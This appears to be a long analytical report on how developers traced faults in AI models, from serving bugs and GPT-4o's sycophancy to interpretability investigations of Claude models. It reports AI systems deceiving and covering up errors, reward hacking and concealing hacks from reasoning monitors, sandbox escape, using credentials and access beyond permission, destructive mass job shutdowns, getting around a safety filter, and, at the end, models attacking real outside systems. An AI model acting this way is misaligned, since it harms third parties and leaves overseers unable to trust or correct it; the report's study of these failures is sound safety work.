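Failures that are obvious in the output are easier to find. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began mixing Spanish and English unintelligibly, inventing words and repeating phrases, as VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) described. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the problem to an optimization released that day. Inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" when picking tokens.

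OpenAI's status page moved from "investigating" to "identified" in seven minutes, and the service was back to normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice. OpenAI didn't explain how it found the fault, but engineers would have had an obvious place to start, because there was a release that day and the failure occurred only on some GPUs. Gibberish is also a typical symptom of bugs in inference engines. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of these bugs cause no crash, and it lists garbled characters, incoherent text and repeated strings among the signs to test for.

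In this case, the activations themselves may have been wrong, if the faulty kernels ran inside the model's layers and not only in the final choice of token. A sparse autoencoder trained on healthy activations would probably have reconstructed the corrupted ones poorly. But that would only have shown that something was wrong, which users had already shown by posting gibberish outputs on X. To find the faulty kernel, engineers would still have had to compare its output with the correct result.

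### Claude Code in 2026

The model weights did not change during Anthropic's next major quality problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes complaints about the company's coding agent that varied with when people used it and which features they relied on. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, again listed three overlapping causes, all in the product built around the model. Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm that its serving layer was unaffected, which ruled out the kind of fault found the previous year.

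On March 4, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The setting is sent with every request, so Anthropic could find this cause without detailed investigation once it believed the complaints.

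The second change was harder to diagnose. From March 26, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning just once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

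Examining the model's activations would have been a roundabout way to find this bug. They might have shown that the model had no trace of its earlier reasons, but it was already clear from the text of the request that the reasoning was missing. AI code review did find the bug later, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code along with the related code it needed for context, though Opus 4.6 missed it.

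The third cause was an instruction added to the system prompt on April 16. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed prompt lines one at a time, as xAI had done with Grok, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

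Interpretability could have explained why a limit on length made Claude worse at coding, which the ablation did not. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit may have cut text that helped the model reason. Researchers could test this by looking for features in the text between tool calls that influence the code Claude writes afterwards. A simpler first step would be to lift the 25-word and 100-word limits separately to see which one made Claude worse. Either result might help Anthropic write a better instruction, but it already had enough evidence to delete this one.

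## How were GPT-4o's sycophancy and other training faults traced?

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to one release within days, but it has published no experiment showing which part of that release caused it. The serving bugs that degraded Claude did not change the model's weights, so engineers could compare a faulty server with a healthy one. The GPT-4o release, however, was a retrained model, and the fault was in what it had learned.

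### Released on Thursday, withdrawn on Monday

The release began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and some soon posted alarming replies from it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

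By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and gave little detail. Willison called the explanation "relatively thin".

OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It particularly suspected the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users sometimes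 prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why a small reward can matter

In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

An invented example shows how a modest new signal can change behaviour. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, U its score on user feedback, and w the weight on feedback. The total reward is

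R = (1 − w)·P + w·U.

An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.2 when feedback has no weight, and the flattering one overtakes it only when that weight exceeds one third. A weight of 0.1 or 0.2 therefore looks safe.

But training also responds to the size of the lead. Many reinforcement learning methods penalize a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and at the optimum of such a method

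odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp((R_flattering − R_honest) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say the model starts out flattering users 10% of the time and β is 0.05. Training on the primary signal alone cuts flattery to 0.2% of answers. With w at 0.1 the figure is 0.7%, at 0.2 it is 2%, and at 0.3 it is 7%, although the honest answer still earns the higher reward in every case. At 0.4 it reaches 20%.

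Other changes that reduce the honest answer's lead also multiply the odds of flattery. Three changes that each tripled those odds would together multiply them by 27, even though each might look harmless when tested alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's suspicion that the changes were harmful in combination. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or scores, so nobody outside the company can put real numbers into the formula.

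### What the testers noticed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, "generally looked good". Users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

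The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results and launched, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers.

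The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model on a reward derived from such clicks. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both the reward and the test, so a good test result couldn't show whether the model was better or only more flattering.

OpenAI could explain with some confidence why the update shipped, because it had records of its own decisions. The root cause, in NASA's organizational sense, was a review process that didn't treat a model's bad personality as grounds for stopping a launch. OpenAI promised to change that and to add tests for sycophancy. Examining the model's activations would not have improved this part of the explanation.

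### How firm was the diagnosis?

OpenAI was much less sure why the model had become sycophantic. It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model with any single change left out. Almost three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had still published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged any independent verification.

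The main suspected cause was OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, though it is unclear how new that use was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first post had described teaching its models with this data as part of its normal practice.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law. OpenAI's longer account mentions the prompt only as part of the fix. OpenAI's prompt edit that Sunday reduced much of the harm, but that doesn't prove the original prompt caused it. xAI also used a prompt to suppress Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk, which no prompt had caused.

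OpenAI could have tested two of these suspected causes without retraining. It could have counted the withdrawn model's flattering replies under the old and new system messages, then with memory on and off. If it ran these tests, it hasn't published the results.

Some later writers dropped OpenAI's caveats. *M-CARE* (2026), which describes AI misbehaviour in the style of clinical case reports, relies on OpenAI's public statements and gives the cause as "RLHF feedback loop miscalibration" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). This diagnosis is probably right in outline, but there is no more evidence for it than when OpenAI called it an early assessment.

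### Similar faults in other models

Researchers have since found that sycophancy can be detected in some models' activations. A persona direction is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. One way to find the direction for sycophancy is to take the average activations over sycophantic answers and subtract the average over non-sycophantic ones. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that steering along such directions can control sycophancy, then tests directions for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, on the open models Gemma and Qwen. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen, as a direction built to target sycophancy. None of this work used the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

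OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mention sycophancy as a motivation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, but they analyzed copies of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on deliberately bad answers. With a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or suppress the resulting misbehaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied behaviour closer to the April fault. They took an unnamed model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and compared 148 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts. The feature that contributed most to the bad replies was one for provocative, over-the-top writing, typically angry political argument, which few people would have guessed from reading the transcripts. The finding explains how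 a model produces undue validation, but it doesn't identify which of OpenAI's changes taught GPT-4o to flatter.

Interpretability's contribution to the GPT-4o case rates "applied only afterwards by others" on the four-grade scale, but only because the scale counts work on similar models.

### Counting goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave a much more convincing explanation of a sillier fault, its models' growing habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

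This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit got worse with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt asked for "playful use of language", but OpenAI thought this explained only part of the difference.

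OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. If the answers had been to different tasks, the higher scores might only have reflected that goblins were common in tasks that tend to score well, such as fantasy stories.

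Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt through training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggested that the habit had spread. It also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model rewarded for mentioning goblins does so more often, and if developers reuse its answers as training examples, the next model learns the habit even without the reward.

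OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to reduce mentions of goblins.

OpenAI had direct evidence against the Nerdy reward, because training pushes a model toward whatever the reward scores highly. The evidence that this reward also caused the goblin mentions to spread is weaker, because OpenAI didn't report training a model without it to see whether they still appeared. Even so, the diagnosis is much better than the one for sycophancy. OpenAI reached it by counting words and comparing scores, and reported no evidence from the model's activations.

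### Notes to an imaginary reviewer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company caught a training fault in Claude Mythos Preview before release and discarded three days of reinforcement learning in February 2026. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

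Some training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) did mention a reviewer in their prompts. Anthropic concluded that the model had carried the habit over from these environments to the others. The company resumed training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before the habits appeared, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the habits again.

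Anthropic could narrow down the cause more with this rollback than OpenAI could with its own, because checkpoints show roughly when in training a habit began, while OpenAI was comparing two finished releases. Engineers could also search the environments' prompts for the word "reviewer". But Anthropic gave no counts and didn't say whether the notes returned after the repair, so outsiders have to take the explanation largely on trust. It reported no evidence from the model's internals for this diagnosis.

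Anthropic later tested the broader idea that exploitable training environments make models behave badly. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated computer it was working in) and tampered with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that such environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to any particular incident. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the sole cause of its models' problems.

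### A penalty on the wrong text

The best comparison comes from a training accident at Google. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

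During training, terms associated with reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

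In a comparable run after Google had stopped the reward from seeing the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, because a model can learn to exploit a faulty reward whether or not its reasoning is penalized.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training software. It then froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments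 for various problems. Anthropic explained how the exposure happened but gave no figure for its effect on the models' reasoning. Google could estimate the effect in its own case because it had a second run to compare.

### When many changes ship together

Developers had something specific to look for in the cases of the goblins, the notes to a reviewer and the silent hacking, and they used training records to work out where to look. In April 2025, OpenAI knew what it had changed in GPT-4o, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy and had combined several changes in one model.

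Separating the effects of such a combination of changes by retraining takes many training runs. With n changes there are 2ⁿ possible versions of the model, so testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named would take eight runs, and ten changes would take 1,024. Leaving out one change at a time takes only n runs, but the results can mislead, just as they can when deleting Grok's prompt lines one by one.

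OpenAI could have used the method from the goblin case on the thumbs reward. OpenAI would compare the scores each reward signal gave to a candid and a flattering answer to the same prompt, and repeat this for other pairs. This would require no retraining and, with OpenAI's weights, would supply the numbers missing from the formula above. The comparison wouldn't test memory or fresher data, which affect the model in other ways.

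Interpretability might have helped most before OpenAI combined the changes. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers into otherwise good training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, but their behavioural test found no misalignment until the bad share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. OpenAI often tests training changes separately before combining them. If a sycophancy feature had risen a little after each one, it could have revealed that several changes were each making the model slightly more sycophantic.

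A larger behavioural test might have done the same job. In the invented example, distinguishing a flattery rate of 0.2% from one of 0.7% at three standard errors would take roughly 3,600 graded replies from each version, which is feasible for a company that can retrain GPT-4o. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

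A behavioural test requires somebody to think of the behaviour first, which OpenAI failed to do before launch. Comparing a model's internal features before and after training depends less on this. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they changed, using only the training data and not their misalignment test, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. Somebody would still have to read through such a list and recognize the problem, and the researchers didn't know how to check which features mattered without a known misbehaviour to test against. They also expected ordinary post-training to be harder to analyze than their brief fine-tuning, because it is longer and changes more of the model at once.

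## Has looking inside a model ever identified the cause of a fault?

Looking inside a model has identified the cause of a fault in at least two cases, though neither was a public incident. Anthropic's researchers were studying two odd behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6 while testing it before its release in February 2026. Evidence from inside the model led them to the faulty training data behind one behaviour and overturned their first explanation of the other. The details come from a research paper and from system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that developers publish with new models.

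A postmortem has to explain an incident the public has already seen, whether or not interpretability helps. Researchers writing a paper or system card can choose their examples, so these cases can show that internal analysis sometimes finds a cause, but not how often it does.

Faults are also easier to investigate before a model is released. Researchers have the weights, the training data and complete transcripts, without the privacy limits that slowed Anthropic's work on its serving bugs. They can also keep studying why the model misbehaves after a public emergency would have ended, whereas xAI could stop once deleting a few lines had stopped Grok's posts. But outsiders never had the early versions of the model, so they can't repeat the work.

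### How a natural language autoencoder works

Several of these investigations used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models and explain how they did it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

They start by running the model on ordinary text and recording its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They then train two copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, V(h) the description and R the reconstructor, the error is

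‖h − R(V(h))‖².

A small error earns the verbalizer a high reward, and reinforcement learning makes similar descriptions more likely. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns to turn the descriptions into closer matches. Because the words are the only route from one copy to the other, leaving something important out of the description usually makes the rebuilt activation worse. Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

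FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than a constant guess, and 1 is perfect. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation instead of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a model reading them must be "thinking about". They first trained both copies on these guesses, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

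NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips after the warm start. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about five million tokens. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an investigator who already has an NLA can reuse it on a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model.

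### Why a description can be invented

A description can score highly and still be false, because training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, and a false statement can help if it is close enough. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a particular set of royal annals that the text never mentioned. This was wrong but presumably still pointed the reconstructor toward Korean history. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can add details that tend to accompany what the activation contains, even if the activation doesn't contain them.

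The guesses used in the warm start are another possible source of error. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that replaced those guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Evidently the two copies can learn a code in which false sentences carry real information.

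Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false.

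*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also objects that the reconstructor's activation comes from a model that has just read a description inside a fixed prompt, which is a different state from the one researchers want to explain. A close match shows that the description picks out the right activation, but not that the model was reasoning in the way described.

Anthropic's researchers trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. Their tests support both practices, at least for claims about the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, acknowledges that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. The researchers therefore look for confirmation from other methods before fully trusting a description.

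### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a user wrote in despair at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The internal evidence suggested that the trigger came before the word "vodka", which looks like an obvious trigger. Anthropic ran an early form of NLA, which it then called an activation oracle, on each word of the prompt. The descriptions already mentioned Russian at "next", several words before "vodka", and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for Russia also became active there. At "sitting", also before "vodka", the description included the phrase "broken English, likely translated from Russian".

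Anthropic repeated the analysis on five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool wasn't producing language names at random.

Anthropic published these findings in February without giving a cause, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supplied one in May. They had replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This ordinary experiment confirmed that the drink wasn't responsible. Since the model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" language before it had any plausible clue, they suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on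 such pairs would learn to detect faint traces of translation and answer in the language they suggested. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

That discovery is the main confirmation of the cause. They didn't report how many faulty examples there were or whether these covered all five languages, and nobody has published a test of whether a model trained without the examples stops switching. The explanation is probably right, because pairing English prompts with Russian answers teaches almost exactly the behaviour that Anthropic saw. But it may not cover every case of language switching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, lists unexpected switching during training, including foreign characters in the middle of code.

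A search of the training data would probably have found the faulty examples without any evidence from inside the model. Software can identify the language of a text with little compute, so investigators could have followed the symptom and listed every example with an English prompt and an answer in another language. The list would include legitimate translation requests, but a prompt that never asked for another language would stand out.

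Reading the model's outputs would have helped less, because they contain no hint of translation. The traces in the prompts may also be too faint for a reader to notice. In a test reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself.

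On the contribution scale, the wrong-language case is *supporting*, just short of *decisive*. The lead from inside the model came first, and Anthropic credits it with helping researchers find the data. But Anthropic hasn't claimed that nobody would have searched the data without the lead, and the search seems obvious enough that someone probably would have.

### Working out 24 and writing 48

While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes worked out one answer and then repeatedly wrote another, a behavior Anthropic called "answer thrashing". In the system card's example, the model was asked for the area of a triangle. It correctly calculated 24, wrote 48, pointed out the mistake, and wrote 48 again. It blamed the error on a demon, wrote several times that the answer was 24, and finally submitted 48.

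Anthropic attributed this to an incorrect label. During training, the answer key had listed 48 for this problem, so the model had received more reward for the wrong answer than for the right one. It had apparently memorized 48, and the memorized answer competed with the one it calculated.

Two interpretability methods supported this explanation. An attribution graph traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still processing the problem. This is strong evidence against a mistake in the working, because the model hadn't started it yet. The activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

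Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, however, that they already suspected the labels before they used NLAs to investigate. They could also have tested this hypothesis by changing a number in the problem so that the correct answer became, say, 30. If the model still kept writing 48, memory would be the likely reason. Comparing how often the model thrashed on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems would have shown whether wrong labels explained the behaviour in general, but Anthropic reported only that thrashing "often" occurred where the label was wrong.

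That comparison would have been useful, because the explanation turned out to be too narrow. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the same behaviour on variable names in code, which have no answer key. After seeing more varied examples, it now thinks that memorized sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. The attribution graph had probably explained the triangle correctly, but a graph of one transcript couldn't show whether the explanation applied more widely.

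Anthropic also found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but it doesn't explain the behaviour, since it was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. In Mythos Preview, activity linked to negative emotions, averaged over 40 examples, rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer. That timing suggests the activity was more a response to the error than a cause of it.

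The internal evidence on answer thrashing is *supporting*. It made memorization more convincing, but the training labels had already pointed there.

### A suspicion of deceit

A less well-known case in the Opus 4.6 system card better fits the top grade. Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and that the tool had returned that number.

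Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was deliberately misreporting the tool's output. An attribution graph instead suggested that the model had worked out an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, a feature for numbers ending in 91 from that earlier calculation appeared to outweigh one for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's output.

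The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. Anthropic concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy afterwards and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. To check this, researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

Without the graph, Anthropic would probably have published deliberate deception as the cause, or no cause at all. That makes the contribution *decisive* on this report's scale, with some qualifications. The suspicion of deception had come partly from other internal evidence, so the graph was correcting an impression that interpretability had helped create. Anthropic reported no repair that depended on knowing the cause. A behavioural test might also have led to this conclusion. Researchers could have given the model sums too hard for it to solve while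 reading. If it then reported the rigged results faithfully, its earlier calculation would have been the likely cause of the misreporting.

### What Mythos Preview did, and what it represented

The Mythos Preview system card describes a much larger investigation of this kind. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while using early versions of the model internally. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. In others, it searched for passwords and access tokens that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a few cases, it seemed to hide what it had done. A 24-hour safety review before the internal deployment had missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only as staff used the model and Anthropic monitored the transcripts.

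Anthropic then examined some of these transcripts with SAE features and activation verbalizers, as it then called the describing half of an NLA. Sometimes the readings mostly repeated what the model had written. In one session, the model accidentally saw an answer it was supposed to estimate without looking. It submitted that answer and chose a margin of error that would look, in its words, "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so, but the model's own writing already revealed the cover-up.

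No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, so Anthropic concluded that the exposure was an accident. This is fairly weak evidence, because an SAE may not have a feature for the relevant concept. Anthropic gives that explanation in another case, where the verbalizer repeatedly mentioned a grader but no feature for graders appeared.

In a different session, the model's intent was less clear from the transcript. The model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and made its exploit delete itself after running. According to a comment in the code, the deletion was meant to keep later comparisons between files clean. But features for concealment were active, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". These readings made an innocent explanation harder to believe, although the model had also called its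 approach "sneaky" in plain text.

The two tools sometimes gave conflicting evidence. In one case, after a safety filter blocked a dangerous permission setting, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting around a check but didn't regard this as wrong. That may be correct, but researchers could have fitted either a guilty or an innocent explanation to evidence this flexible.

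### Steering the model toward recklessness

Anthropic tested which internal states affected destructive behaviour by steering the model with directions for emotions and character traits. It resampled real coding sessions from just before the model had done something destructive.

Steering the model with directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made it less likely to stop and think, and more likely to do something destructive. Directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist. Without steering, the directions for positive emotions were also more active than usual just before destructive actions. In NASA's terms, these emotions look like a contributing factor, because they made recklessness more likely but don't explain why the model considered a reckless option at all.

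Another test shows that an active feature can be misleading. In one session, a user asked the model to sign and submit some code, but the model lacked the credentials and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched a running program's memory for access tokens while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active.

Suppressing that feature reduced the searching, as expected if the feature drove it. But moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognized the danger and refused. An investigator who saw only that the feature was active couldn't have told whether it was increasing or reducing the searching.

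Anthropic also tried to find out how training had produced these behaviours. It resampled the model's misbehaviour from both the pretrained model and the finished one. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had become more common during later training, while concealment and destructive actions had become slightly less common. Researchers had trouble tracing these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect could change during training. In some cases they had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misbehaviour, and they found examples that had directly rewarded similar conduct.

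### Did the readings change the verdict?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had taken reckless shortcuts to finish its users' tasks and was not pursuing a hidden goal of its own. The internal readings are consistent with this, but Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion without them, because it had a great deal of other evidence, including behavioural audits, monitoring of internal use and reviews of training transcripts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the overall risk from the model "very low, but higher than for previous models", and refers to only a "limited amount" of internal investigation on recent models.

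The readings did change how Anthropic described the incidents. It wrote that the early versions had been aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear. The transcripts alone would not support so strong a claim, and a developer might reasonably respond differently to a knowing cover-up than to a careless mistake. But Anthropic says only that it adjusted training with these behaviours in mind, without attributing any particular adjustment to the readings. Their contribution to explaining the incidents is therefore *supporting*.

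Internal evidence may have been more useful for finding faults that nobody had noticed. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged transcripts where one of them was unusually active. In one transcript, the model needed to delete files but had no tool for it, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so. The cause was a bug in the training scenario, which should have supplied the tool. The feature's activity gave researchers a reason to read the transcript, though anyone reading it could have worked out the cause.

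Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed. It is hard to tell whether those fixes depended on the internal evidence, because Anthropic doesn't list them. It was also using Claude Opus 4.6 to summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and look for odd behaviour in the text, which might have exposed the same problems.

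## What did behavioural tests show about the Claude intrusions disclosed in 2026?

Behavioural tests showed that Claude Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not explain its attack on real systems. When Anthropic weakened the belief, the model attacked about as often. Anthropic had relied on statements of this kind in its first account of the Claude intrusions, in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 9, describes the tests and covers four incidents involving four different models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a separate incident that occurred in testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

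### Four exercises that reached the internet

All four models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for Anthropic, built the exercises. Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access but set no limits on where the models could look for the data. The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

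| Model | What went wrong in the exercise, apart from the open connection | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing certain; the exercise may have had no solution within its limits | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model entered one security company's database | The session timed out |
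| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
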